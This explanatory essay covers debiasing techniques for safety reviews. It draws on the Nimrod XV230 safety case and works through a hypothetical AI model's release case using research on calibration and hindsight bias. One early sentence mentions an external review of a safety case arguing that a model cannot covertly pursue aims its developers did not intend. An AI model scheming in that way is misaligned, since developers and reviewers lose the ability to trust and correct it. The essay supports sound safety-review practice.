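# Pre-mortems, devil's advocacy and consider-the-opposite in safety reviews

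## Safety cases, release decisions and the pull towards a favourable answer

Consider-the-opposite, the pre-mortem and devil's advocacy are techniques for getting people to look for reasons why a conclusion they favour might be wrong. A company that wants to put an aircraft, a reactor or an artificial intelligence (AI) model into use writes down why the system is safe enough, has someone check the reasoning, and then decides. The techniques suit this kind of safety review because many of the people involved have some reason to hope the system is approved, and people tend to find support for the conclusion they hope for.

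### The safety case and the decision it feeds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The wording goes back to the UK Ministry of Defence. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, which guides the operators of British military aircraft, calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its example, the objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope specifies who may use the model, with which safeguards, and when the argument expires.

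The argument in a safety case is a hierarchy of claims, and the argument or evidence below each claim must support it. A claim near the top might be that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and one further down might be that testers gave the model the best available tools when they tried to get it to help. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to use it.

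Buhl and colleagues describe three stages. The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and the people with authority, such as a board of directors or a regulator, decide. For an AI model, this release decision is whether to deploy the model, inside the company or to the public, delay it or withhold it. Each company has its own procedure for making the decision, and outsiders cannot always see whether the safety case played a part. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to do severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They could not establish whether the argument had informed the deployment decision or was only exploratory research.

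Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and the offshore oil industry followed after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Safety cases appealed because operators, who know their own systems, would have to show that they understood the dangers instead of following rules that regulators had written for older technology. But this also means that the party with the most to gain from a favourable answer makes the argument for safety. Barrett and colleagues name confirmation bias and conflicted incentives as threats to cases that developers write for themselves. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Critics such as the safety researcher Nancy Leveson have long warned of false assurance.

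Reviewers are under more pressure to reach a favourable answer when the system is already finished. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI safety cases tend to justify a finished system, whereas engineers in older industries build the case alongside the design. Fixing a serious flaw in a finished model is expensive, and a reviewer can avoid asking for the change by finding an excuse for the flaw.

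### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft that had entered service in 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the British government's published report of an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, run back along the fuselage into an enclosed bay and touched a duct carrying very hot air. No part needed to fail for this to happen, because modifications that manufacturers had made over some twenty years had built the danger into the design.

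The Nimrod had a safety case that should have caught the problem. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the ministry's Nimrod project team drew it up between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to Haddon-Cave's review, as quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. In the review's executive summary, reprinted by a training firm as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Under that assumption, the safety case was only a way to document what everybody thought they already knew, and the work became a paperwork exercise.

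The safety case contained obvious errors. According to the Military Aviation Authority, it listed a fire detection and suppression system in the bay where the fire started, but the bay had neither. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot-air duct, and did not disclose at the handover meetings how many it had left that way. The project team later rated the duct hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the BAE Systems reports. Three organisations, including an independent adviser, therefore had the chance to object.

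Bias explains only part of this. Haddon-Cave also found incompetence and cynicism. In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, he described a ministry under orders to cut the output costs of its logistics organisation by 20%, and a project team leader preoccupied with savings. An exercise that improves people's reasoning does not relieve that budget pressure. Still, the assumption of safety came first in his diagnosis of the safety case. In a speech eight years later, Haddon-Cave (2017) again listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of a regime that had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He had proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that writers would start from what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed the idea and rejected it.

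### Confirmation bias in a safety review

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read and weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a survey of the psychological research, distinguishes it from the work of a defence lawyer, who knowingly builds a one-sided case in a court where everyone allows for that. People with confirmation bias build a one-sided case while thinking they are weighing the evidence. The writers of a safety case are somewhere between the two, since their task is to argue for safety. The larger danger is that a reviewer will start arguing for safety too, without noticing.

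Part of the bias comes from how people look for evidence. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960, participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing more triplets. Those who suspected "successive even numbers" typically proposed more successive even numbers. If the true rule was "any increasing numbers", all of these triplets fitted it, so the tests did not expose the wrong guess. The Nimrod safety case contains a more serious example. It stated that the hot-air duct operated only during engine start, when crews routinely used it throughout flight. The Military Aviation Authority takes this as a sign that the case was prepared without operators, who would have spotted the mistake.

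People can still interpret the evidence they receive in a biased way. An observation D supports a hypothesis H to the extent that D is more probable if H is true than if H is false. Statisticians express this as the likelihood ratio, P(D|H) / P(D|not-H). Nickerson reports that people often consider only the numerator. They ask whether the evidence fits their belief, but not whether it would fit the opposite just as well. For example, if a design flaw destroyed one aircraft every 40 years on average (an invented figure), a fleet with that flaw would still have about a 47% chance of matching the 30 years of successful flying without such an accident. The clean record is therefore only about twice as likely for a sound fleet as for a flawed one, which is some support for safety but far from proof. People can also reject unwelcome evidence too readily. In 1998 an airworthiness team warned that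 falling manpower and experience threatened the safe operation of the Nimrods, and officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

The result is overconfidence. The test for it is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. When a well-calibrated reviewer is 90% confident in each of a set of claims, about nine in ten turn out to be true. The Nimrod safety case put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. Service records showed 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had one a fortnight. In a mock-jury study that Nickerson cites, participants who used the evidence selectively to build a single story were more confident in their verdicts than those who tried to weigh both sides.

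Two further findings in Nickerson's survey bear on how to correct this bias. People show it even about hypotheses in which they have no stake, so bringing in an outsider removes a motive for the bias but not the bias itself. More encouragingly, participants who had failed to come up with reasons against their own view could do so when an experimenter explicitly asked. At least on ordinary controversial questions, then, people can find such reasons but need to be prompted.

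### Three ways to supply the occasion

Consider-the-opposite is an instruction to ask how the opposite conclusion could be true, or how one would judge the same evidence if it had pointed the other way. A Nimrod engineer following it would have had to explain how an aircraft could fly for 30 years and still have a fatal flaw.

A pre-mortem changes the assumed outcome to failure. A group leader tells the members that the plan has failed, and each of them writes down why. This relies on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Using this method, the Nimrod team would have assumed that the aircraft had burnt and worked back to a cause.

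In devil's advocacy, an organisation assigns someone to argue against a proposal, whatever they believe, so that opposition no longer depends on somebody volunteering. At the Nimrod handover meetings, one engineer might have had the job of arguing that the open hazards made sign-off impossible. Nobody can know whether any of this would have saved XV230.

### A worked example: model M

A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare the techniques. A developer wants to release a model, M, to anyone with an online account. In testing, M gave no dangerous help, however the testers framed their requests. The safety case concludes that M is safe enough for public use, and it rests on seven claims:

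1. The developer's list of ways in which M could cause catastrophic harm is complete.
2. The testers drew out everything M can do.
3. The test tasks are as hard as real use.
4. M behaves in use as it behaved under test.
5. Monitoring catches the misuse that M's refusals let through.
6. Tools and updates that arrive after release will not carry M beyond what the testers examined.
7. Nobody can steal M and run a copy without its safeguards.

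All seven claims must hold, and they are independent, meaning that the truth of one makes no other more or less likely. The probability that the whole case holds is therefore the product of the seven probabilities. A reviewer who is 98% sure of each claim should be only 87% sure of the case (0.98 to the seventh power). To be 95% sure of the case, the reviewer would need to be more than 99% sure of every claim. Real claims are seldom independent, since a developer who overrates the tests may well overrate the monitoring too, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple.

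The claim about test difficulty deserves most of the attention. If real users press harder or more cleverly than the testers did, M would have passed whether or not it is safe in use, so the good results are weak evidence of safety. If the reviewer's confidence in that claim falls from 98% to 60%, confidence in the whole case falls from 87% to 53%.

### What experiments measure

Researchers who test these techniques do not all measure the same thing. Five outcomes recur.

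| Outcome | What the experimenter records | The same thing in a review of model M |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How sure participants are of a judgement | The probability a reviewer gives to the claim about test difficulty |
| Number of reasons | How many objections or causes of failure participants list | The count of written reasons why the release could go wrong |
| Quality of reasons | Judges' ratings of how specific, relevant or new the reasons are | Whether an objection names a kind of request that the testers never tried |
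| Accuracy | How close judgements come to the known answer, including calibration over many judgements | Whether the claim turns out to be true |
| The decision | What participants choose | Release, delay or withhold |

Lower confidence is an improvement only for reviewers who were overconfident, though after the Nimrod case it can look like progress in general. Suppose reviewers give 95% to a hundred claims and 80 of them turn out to be true. A technique that lowers their confidence to 80% corrects their calibration. If 95 of the claims had been true, the same technique would have made their calibration worse. In neither case does it help reviewers tell true claims from false ones, which they need to do when reviewing M.

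Counting reasons also misleads because a reviewer could list a dozen ways for the monitoring of M to fail and never think about the test tasks. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases for this lack of proportion, saying they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Rating the quality of reasons is better, but the ratings depend on the raters. Nickerson cites a study in which many people rated one-sided arguments above two-sided ones. An objection can also be specific and well argued but false.

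Accuracy is the most important measure for a safety reviewer and the hardest to obtain. To measure it, experimenters need questions whose answers they can look up or wait for. No one can wait to see whether a model meets a limit of one catastrophe in ten million years, so reviewers can only infer whether accuracy results from checkable questions apply to a release decision.

Finally, the exercise can leave the decision unchanged even if it changes everything else. A fall in confidence from 87% to 53% makes no difference if the board will release M at anything above 50%, or if it requires 99% and would have refused M before the exercise began. A changed decision may also be worse, since holding back a safe model has disadvantages too. And good reasons only help if someone with the power to act listens to them. In 1998 the airworthiness team gave reasons that Haddon-Cave later called "very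 prescient", but management did not sufficiently heed them in the eight years before the fire.

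## Asking how the opposite could be true

Consider-the-opposite is the easiest of the three techniques to use. A reviewer working alone can apply it to one claim in a few minutes. The idea is also old. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, credit Francis Bacon with first noticing that people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Social observers have long urged people to consider such possibilities, as Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) note. Psychologists have turned this advice into specific instructions and tested them. The early results were encouraging, but later ones were more doubtful.

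### Two forms of the instruction

The more common form of the instruction is to give reasons against one's own view. A reviewer writes down the conclusion she is leaning towards, for example that the test tasks for model M are as hard as real use. She then writes the best reason she can find to think it is false, and only afterwards states how confident she is. If she stated her confidence straight away, she would probably base it on whatever supporting reasons came to mind first.

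The other form, the reversed-result question, applies to a piece of evidence. The reviewer takes a study whose result she welcomes and asks whether she would rate it as highly if the same study had found the opposite. If she would then have complained about the small sample or the odd choice of tasks, she should complain now, because the sample and the tasks are the same.

Listing reasons helps a reviewer who has not thought of the objections. The reversed-result question helps with a different mistake, judging the evidence by its conclusion, which psychologists call biased assimilation. A reviewer could list good objections to a claim and still accept a poor study that supports it.

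### Comparison with an instruction to be unbiased

In two experiments with 150 participants in total, Lord and colleagues found that prompting people to consider the opposite corrected bias more than asking them to be fair. One experiment tested how people assimilate new evidence about social issues, and the other tested how they check their impressions of someone's personality. In both, the researchers prompted some participants to consider the opposite, either with an explicit instruction or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, and asked others to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

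Comparing the two instructions helps to rule out the explanation that participants were only doing what they guessed the experimenter wanted, as participants often do. A request to be unbiased makes the desired behaviour more obvious than a request to consider the opposite, so if participants had only been trying to please the experimenter, the request to be unbiased should have worked at least as well.

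The request to be fair probably failed because people with confirmation bias believe they are already being fair, so it gives them nothing new to do. Research on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it, found a similar pattern. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) cites earlier work in which urging people to try harder or warning them about hindsight bias did not reduce it, but having them write a short explanation of how they would have accounted for the opposite event reduced it greatly. A line in a review procedure telling reviewers to be objective is therefore unlikely to do much.

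The success of the altered materials also suggests that a document can help prompt readers to consider the opposite. A template for safety cases could print the opposite of each claim beside it. However, nobody in these experiments was reading a safety case, and being less biased about a social issue does not necessarily mean being more accurate.

### Reasons against an answer and calibration

Koriat and his co-authors asked 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, each volunteer chose an answer and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. For another ten, they did the same after filling in a table with all the reasons they could find for and against each answer and rating the strength of every reason.

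Five volunteers gave no usable probabilities. Without the table, the other 68 were 72.0% confident on average and right 62.9% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. With the table, they were 69.7% confident and right 66.9% of the time, which cut the overconfidence to 2.8 points. The fall in confidence was statistically significant, but the rise in correct answers was not.

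The researchers also computed a calibration score, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated group:

calibration score = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(pₖ − cₖ)²

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number of answers to which people gave the probability pₖ, and cₖ is the share of those that were correct. The score fell from 0.022 to 0.005. The square root of the score gives a typical gap between confidence and success, which shrank from about 15 percentage points to about 7. Koriat and colleagues called the improved calibration one of the best they had ever observed.

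Filling in the table might have helped for reasons other than considering the opposite answer, such as the extra effort. To test this, 200 volunteers in a further experiment chose an answer, wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each, and then gave a probability. Every volunteer also answered questions without writing reasons.

| What volunteers wrote | Overconfidence without and with reasons (percentage points) | Calibration score without and with reasons |
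|---|---|---|
| One reason for the answer | 9.8 and 9.4 | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| One reason against it | 7.4 and 5.2 | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 and 5.7 | 0.012 and 0.006 |

Only the group that wrote a reason against its answer had a statistically significant improvement in calibration. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, presumably because people think of supporting reasons without help. This also counts against the explanation that the extra effort improved calibration, since both groups had to write something.

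It is less certain that adding a supporting reason spoils the effect. The calibration score fell by 0.006 both in the group that wrote only a reason against and in the group that wrote one of each, though the fall in the second group could more easily be due to chance. Koriat and colleagues did find some further support for their view. Another 44 people wrote one reason for each answer before choosing, and their calibration did not improve. They also noticed that when people wrote one of each, the contrary reason often only qualified the supporting one. A reviewer who writes "the tests were thorough, although they could have covered more languages" is doing much the same. It seems sensible for a review form to ask for the objection by itself.

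People found the task hard. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 volunteers asked to write a reason against their answer, because they wrote only or mostly reasons in favour. The improvement remained significant with them included. An organisation that adds this step to a review should expect some reviewers to do the same and should read what they write.

Two findings limit how much this exercise can help a safety reviewer. The overconfidence that remained after people completed the full table of reasons was mostly in answers they rated 90% or 100% likely to be right. Those are the probabilities that matter in a safety case, where a reviewer may assign 98% to each of seven claims. People who wrote down contrary reasons also barely used them to decide which answers to doubt. Their confidence in an answer rose with the strength of the first reason in its favour (a correlation of 0.66), but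 was unrelated to the strength of the first reason for the rejected answer (0.00) or the first reason against the chosen one (−0.02). The exercise appears to have made people a little less sure in general, however good the objection was.

This difference is large for M. In the experiment with the table, average confidence fell by about two points. A reviewer who went from 98% to 96% on all seven claims would lower her confidence in the whole case from 87% to 75% without learning which claim to investigate. If she instead found a serious fault in the test tasks, her confidence could drop to the 53% worked out earlier, and she would know what to ask the developer to fix. The experiments give good evidence that people become slightly less confident, but much weaker evidence that they find serious faults. Koriat and his co-authors speculated that people might rely more on contrary reasons if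 they had to state the probability that their answer was wrong, which would be easy to try in a review.

### Plausible alternatives other than the opposite

Explaining how something could happen tends to make it seem more likely. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, participants read the case history of a psychiatric patient and explained why the patient might later have committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. Afterwards they thought the event more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reviews many such findings, on elections, sport and people's own future performance. Someone who has just read a long explanation of why a model is safe has done something similar. The effect also works in the other direction, so a pre-mortem could make failure look more likely than it is.

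Explaining one outcome can bias people's judgment of what is likely, and explaining a second can reduce that bias. Earlier researchers had mostly asked people to explain the opposite outcome, and Hirt and Markman tested whether it had to be the opposite. In three experiments, participants explained either one hypothetical outcome or two, then judged what was likely. In the first two experiments, explaining two outcomes reduced the bias even when the second was not the opposite of the first.

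The paper's example is a pupil who moves from special education into an ordinary class. The pupil's results could improve, stay the same or get worse. A teacher who has explained why they would improve could then explain why they might get worse, but explaining why they might stay the same should also help.

With three possible outcomes, Hirt and Markman could also test why a second explanation works. They favoured the account that it shows people the outcome is less predictable than they thought, and that people then imagine further possibilities nobody asked them about. One alternative was that people average the two outcomes they have explained, so a teacher who explained "better" and "the same" would end up more optimistic than one who explained "worse" and "the same". Another was that the exercise only confuses people, who then choose the middle of the scale and report low confidence.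 The findings supported the account Hirt and Markman favoured. It is the most encouraging of the three for a safety review, because it means that one prompt could lead a reviewer to problems its writer had not foreseen.

In the third experiment, how well the exercise worked depended on how plausible people found the alternative. Asking how everyone could have missed that the test tasks were completely harmless would therefore do little good for M. A more believable alternative is that the tasks are hard enough to represent a curious beginner but too easy to represent a chemist with a month to spare. The developer's claim would then be false for the users who matter most, even though this alternative is not its exact opposite.

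### Asking for too many reasons

Experiments on hindsight bias suggest that asking people for many reasons against a conclusion can work less well than asking for a few. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reports an experiment in which 56 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some students learned who had won, then had to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won, and then estimated the probability of that other outcome. Students who did not know the result and listed nothing put the chance of a given side's victory at 55% on average. Those who listed two ways for the losing side to win put its chance at 45%, a difference small enough to be chance. Those who had to list ten put it at 24%.

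The students in the last group had written far more reasons why the war could have gone differently, yet they were the most certain that it could not have. Sanna and his co-authors attribute this to how difficult the task felt. When people struggle to think of examples, they infer that few exist. Norbert Schwarz had earlier found that people asked to recall twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves less assertive than people asked for six. The pattern reversed when participants could blame the difficulty on distracting background music.

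A second experiment, with 79 students, added a group who knew the winner and listed nothing. This time the students estimated how probable they would have thought the actual result if nobody had told them. Students who did not know the result said 48%. Those who knew it said 58% if they listed nothing, 54% if they listed two alternatives and 68% if they had to list ten. Listing ten alternatives therefore made hindsight bias worse, and listing two did not significantly reduce it. Sanna and colleagues showed only that a short list did no harm, though they are sometimes cited as showing that it works.

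A later experiment, about a future event, gives better evidence for short lists. Sanna and Schwarz, in *Integrating Temporal Biases* (2004), asked 227 psychology students about a real exam. Some listed three or twelve things that might lead them to do well, others listed three or twelve things that might lead them to do badly, and a control group listed nothing. A few minutes before the exam, the control group rated its chances of success at 7.0 on an 11-point scale. Ratings were higher, and about equal, among students who had listed three reasons for success (8.2) and those who had listed twelve reasons for failure (8.0).

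The same experiment also compared predictions with what happened. Four weeks before the exam, students predicted when they would finish studying and how long they would spend on it, and the researchers combined the answers into a single figure in days. The figure averaged 4.4 for students who listed nothing, but only 0.3 for classmates who reported their actual studying just before the exam. Students who had listed three reasons for failure were much more realistic, predicting 1.1. Those who had to list twelve predicted 4.5, which was no more accurate than the predictions of students who listed nothing.

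This seems to conflict with the general-knowledge experiment, in which people listed every reason they could find and became better calibrated. The likely difference is that they had no quota to fill. Koriat and colleagues report an average of just over three reasons per question across all four boxes of the table, so people apparently stopped when they ran out. In the war experiment, students who had to find ten alternatives managed fewer than seven on average and knew they had fallen short. But a hard task does not always backfire, since the volunteers who had to write a single reason against their answer also found that hard, and their calibration improved.

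The effect of listing alternatives also depends on why people think it is difficult. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003) describes two experiments in which participants listed four or twelve ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have turned out differently. It reports that listing twelve increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend went the other way.

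A reviewer of M has good reason to accept that second interpretation. Suppose her form has ten blank lines for ways the test tasks could be too easy, and she fills four. If she has never tried to get a model to misbehave, the empty lines mostly reflect her inexperience, though she may conclude from them that the tests are sound. She should ask someone who has tried. It would be safer to request one or two serious objections on the form and leave room for more.

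### Later tests with weaker results

The early experiments were small, and most used students. In 2023 researchers tested three ways to reduce confirmation bias: consider-the-opposite, teaching participants about the bias, and appealing to social norms. Their study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the results were known. They measured selective exposure, which is choosing to read what agrees with one's views, and biased assimilation. The control group showed both.

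The researchers found little evidence that considering the opposite or teaching people about the bias reduced selective exposure. The appeal to social norms did reduce it, but none of the three techniques had a significant effect on biased assimilation.

Some of the apparent conflict with the earlier work arises because the studies measured different outcomes. The volunteers who answered questions about the Sabines had no stake in the answer, and the researchers measured their calibration. A technique could easily make people less sure of a trivia answer without changing how they read an article about politics. This difference does not explain the conflict with Lord and colleagues, who also studied biased assimilation and found that considering the opposite reduced it.

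Chance and selective publication could explain that disagreement. Two experiments with 150 participants in total, split among several conditions, could easily produce a positive result by chance, and journals have long preferred to publish techniques that work. A registered report avoids this selection because the journal agrees to publish it before anyone knows the results. If so, the true effect on biased assimilation is smaller than it looked in 1984, and may be close to zero.

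But the participants may also not have followed the instruction. Most studies of this kind do not check whether people considered an alternative. They infer it from a change in judgement, so when no change appears, it is hard to tell whether the technique failed or participants skipped it. In the trivia experiment, one volunteer in six failed to write the contrary reasons even when given a blank space for them. People with strong political beliefs may be even less willing to do the exercise. A result that is not statistically significant also does not rule out a small benefit.

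It is unclear from the available evidence which of these explanations is right. The registered report deserves more weight on biased assimilation because of its design, and an organisation should not count on a written reminder to change how its reviewers read evidence. The evidence for listing reasons as a way to improve calibration comes from different experiments, and the 2023 results do not directly contradict it.

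Results with professionals are mixed as well. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), studied anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. In a real-world setting, experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it. A reviewer who opens a safety case and sees that the developer is 98% sure is in a similar position. But when other researchers asked lawyers to think of reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case, the lawyers' calibration did not improve. Lawyers forecasting their own cases have a stake in the answer, as developers do.

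A safety reviewer decides which test logs to open and which extra results to request, and she may choose those likely to support what she already believes before she has any evidence to judge. Nothing in the 2023 results on selective exposure suggests that telling her to consider the opposite will change what she asks for. Setting the list of required evidence in advance would be more reliable.

### The reversed-result question applied to model M

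The reviewer applies the reversed-result question to the claim about test difficulty by imagining that the developer had run the same tasks and M had given dangerous help in many of them. She then asks how she and the developer would have described the tasks.

Suppose each task was a single short question about one step in making a weapon. If M had answered some of them, the developer might well have objected that answering one textbook question is very different from guiding somebody through months of laboratory work. That objection would be reasonable, and it is just as reasonable now that M has refused. By the same reasoning, refusing short questions does not show that M would refuse to help with a long project, particularly if the user never asks for the dangerous part outright.

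Imagining the developer's own defence has given the reviewer a specific reason to doubt the claim. She could have found it by listing objections, but the reversal gives her a place to start. She can also now ask the developer for specific evidence, such as M's results on a series of long projects in which the dangerous step is hidden among ordinary ones. A model that is safe only when asked short questions should do worse on them.

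Imagining the opposite result tests whether a reviewer would still judge the *method* in the same way, not whether that result would have changed her view by the same amount. A good test often gives stronger evidence when it comes out one way than the other. For example, a safe model might pass all the short tasks 99% of the time and a dangerous one 70% of the time (these figures are invented). A pass is then only 1.4 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one (0.99/0.70), while a failure is 30 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one (0.30/0.01). The reviewer can therefore consistently be alarmed by a failure and only slightly reassured by a pass, but she would be inconsistent if she called the tasks realistic after a pass and artificial after a failure.

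To keep the two apart, she can ask about features of the test that do not depend on the result: how long the tasks were, how many attempts the testers made, what tools they had and who decided which answers counted as dangerous. Better still, she can rate these features before she learns whether M passed, so that she doesn't have to rely on her ability to imagine the opposite result.

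## Pre-mortems: explaining a failure as if it had happened

Consider-the-opposite deals with one claim or piece of evidence at a time. A pre-mortem covers the whole plan, so the group can also find faults in how the claims relate or in areas they don't cover. The pre-mortem grew out of a laboratory finding about how people explain events. Later writers have often misreported that finding, and few trials have tested the pre-mortem directly.

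### Certainty, time and the 30% figure

A past event differs from a possible future one in two ways: it is over, and nobody doubts that it happened. In *Back to the future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington examined the two differences separately. Four versions of a question about model M show how an event can have one of these properties without the other.

| | Set in the future | Set in the past |
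|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | M might cause a disaster next year. Why might it? | M might have caused a disaster last year. Why might it have? |
| Certain | M will cause a disaster next year. Why will it? | M caused a disaster last year. Why did it? |

Whether the outcome was certain mattered more than whether it was set in the past or the future. When the researchers described an event as certain, people wrote longer explanations and relied more on specific episodes. A leader who wants these benefits therefore has to tell the group that the plan failed. Asking "Imagine it is next year. What might have gone wrong?" moves the group forward in time but leaves the failure in doubt.

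Certainty probably helps partly because people discussing a possible failure can spend the whole meeting on whether it will happen. Once they accept the failure, they only have its cause left to discuss. The specific episodes also give a safety reviewer something to check, which a statement like "Monitoring may prove inadequate" does not. If she reads "A user spread one request over forty accounts during a holiday weekend", she can ask whether the monitoring compares accounts and who is on duty at weekends.

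Gary Klein, the psychologist who devised the pre-mortem, cited this research as its basis. He wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that imagining an event has already occurred improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But Collins points out in *The premortem* that the 30% refers to the number of reasons people gave, and that Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess their quality. Probably no one could check whether the reasons were correct, since an imagined event has no true cause.

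Listing 30% more reasons is very different in practice from being 30% better at identifying the right ones. Someone who would otherwise have written ten reasons writes thirteen, and the extra three could all be trivial or false. Yet the second claim has spread. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) says pre-mortems make designers 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of how clinics help patients stop smoking, makes the stronger claim of a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying the outcomes themselves. No study has found these gains, so a safety team that adopts the pre-mortem because of them is relying on a misreported result.

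### Klein's procedure

Klein designed the pre-mortem to address a social problem as much as a mental one. People who know a plan's weaknesses are often reluctant to mention them during planning. McDermott (2023) describes how he demonstrated this at a conference workshop in 2022. He gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for questions or comments. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events, but nobody said anything.

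The procedure has five steps. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a fuller guide than Klein's short article, explains the purpose of several of them. EFCOG is a group of contractors that work at US Department of Energy sites, many of them nuclear.

1. Someone briefs the team on the plan. Everybody then explains the failure of the same project. EFCOG extends the briefing into the first period of operation, so that people think about problems in use while the design can still change.
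2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. This makes the outcome certain, and it also makes criticism more polite, because a member who names a weakness is helping to explain a failure that everyone has already accepted. EFCOG's facilitators add lawsuits, dismissals and former colleagues who avoid each other's eyes in the street.
3. For several minutes, each person silently writes down every reason for the failure they can think of, especially those they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic. Working alone stops the most talkative members from setting the direction. EFCOG allows up to 20 minutes and moves on when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing.
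4. The leader asks each person in turn for one reason, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. Taking one reason at a time leaves something for the quieter members to contribute. Klein doesn't explain why the manager goes first, but a manager who criticises the plan presumably makes it safer for others to do so.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan. EFCOG gives this job to the whole team, which writes a response under each risk. Members can also mark the three risks that worry them most.

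Independent evidence supports the silent writing. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, which found that people produce fewer unique ideas when they brainstorm in a group than when they work alone. Klein also does not set a target number of reasons, which is sensible given how quotas backfired in the experiments on hindsight bias. The vote on the three most worrying risks partly addresses Haddon-Cave's complaint that safety cases treat trivial and catastrophic hazards alike.

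In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing to give military planners new software for air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, a man who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting explained that one of the algorithms wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops in the field, so users who needed quick results would wait hours. The developers had already written a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team used the shortcut, and the project succeeded.

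Klein chose the example, so it is little evidence of how often this happens. It does show that participants already knew of both the problem and the solution. A pre-mortem cannot supply knowledge that no participant has, so the choice of participants matters. A Nimrod pre-mortem without flight crew, for instance, would probably not have corrected the mistake about when the hot-air duct ran. EFCOG recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, describes a cybersecurity project by Faily, Parkin and Lyle in which people with no background in information technology could readily contribute.

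Keeping a record can make people less candid. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, recommend pre-mortems for national security strategy but warn that the results could leak to the press or Congress and undermine support. They also fear that participants could use the exercise to water down or delay a plan in a futile attempt to remove all risk. For these reasons they have held their own pre-mortems in a trusted group, with no written record. An AI developer could have similar worries about a document listing the ways its model might kill people. But without a written record, people outside the room can't check whether the company dealt with the dangers it identified.

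### Effects on confidence

In the best-known trial, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for responding to an outbreak of H1N1 influenza. Some students did a pre-mortem, and others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique or did none of these. According to Collins, the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list.

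The comparison between the pre-mortem and the list of cons is the most informative because both groups looked only for weaknesses, so a focus on weaknesses cannot explain the whole difference. Veinott and her co-authors attribute the effect to that focus combined with the assumption that the plan had definitely failed.

The participants then proposed solutions to the problems they had found, and their confidence rose again, most of all among those who had done the pre-mortem. The plan was no safer, because nobody had carried out the solutions, though the rise could be a reasonable response to good ones. A team that lists problems with M and then remedies could likewise end up reassured about a model that has not changed. It would be sensible to ask for a confidence rating before the team discusses remedies, and for another only after someone has tested them.

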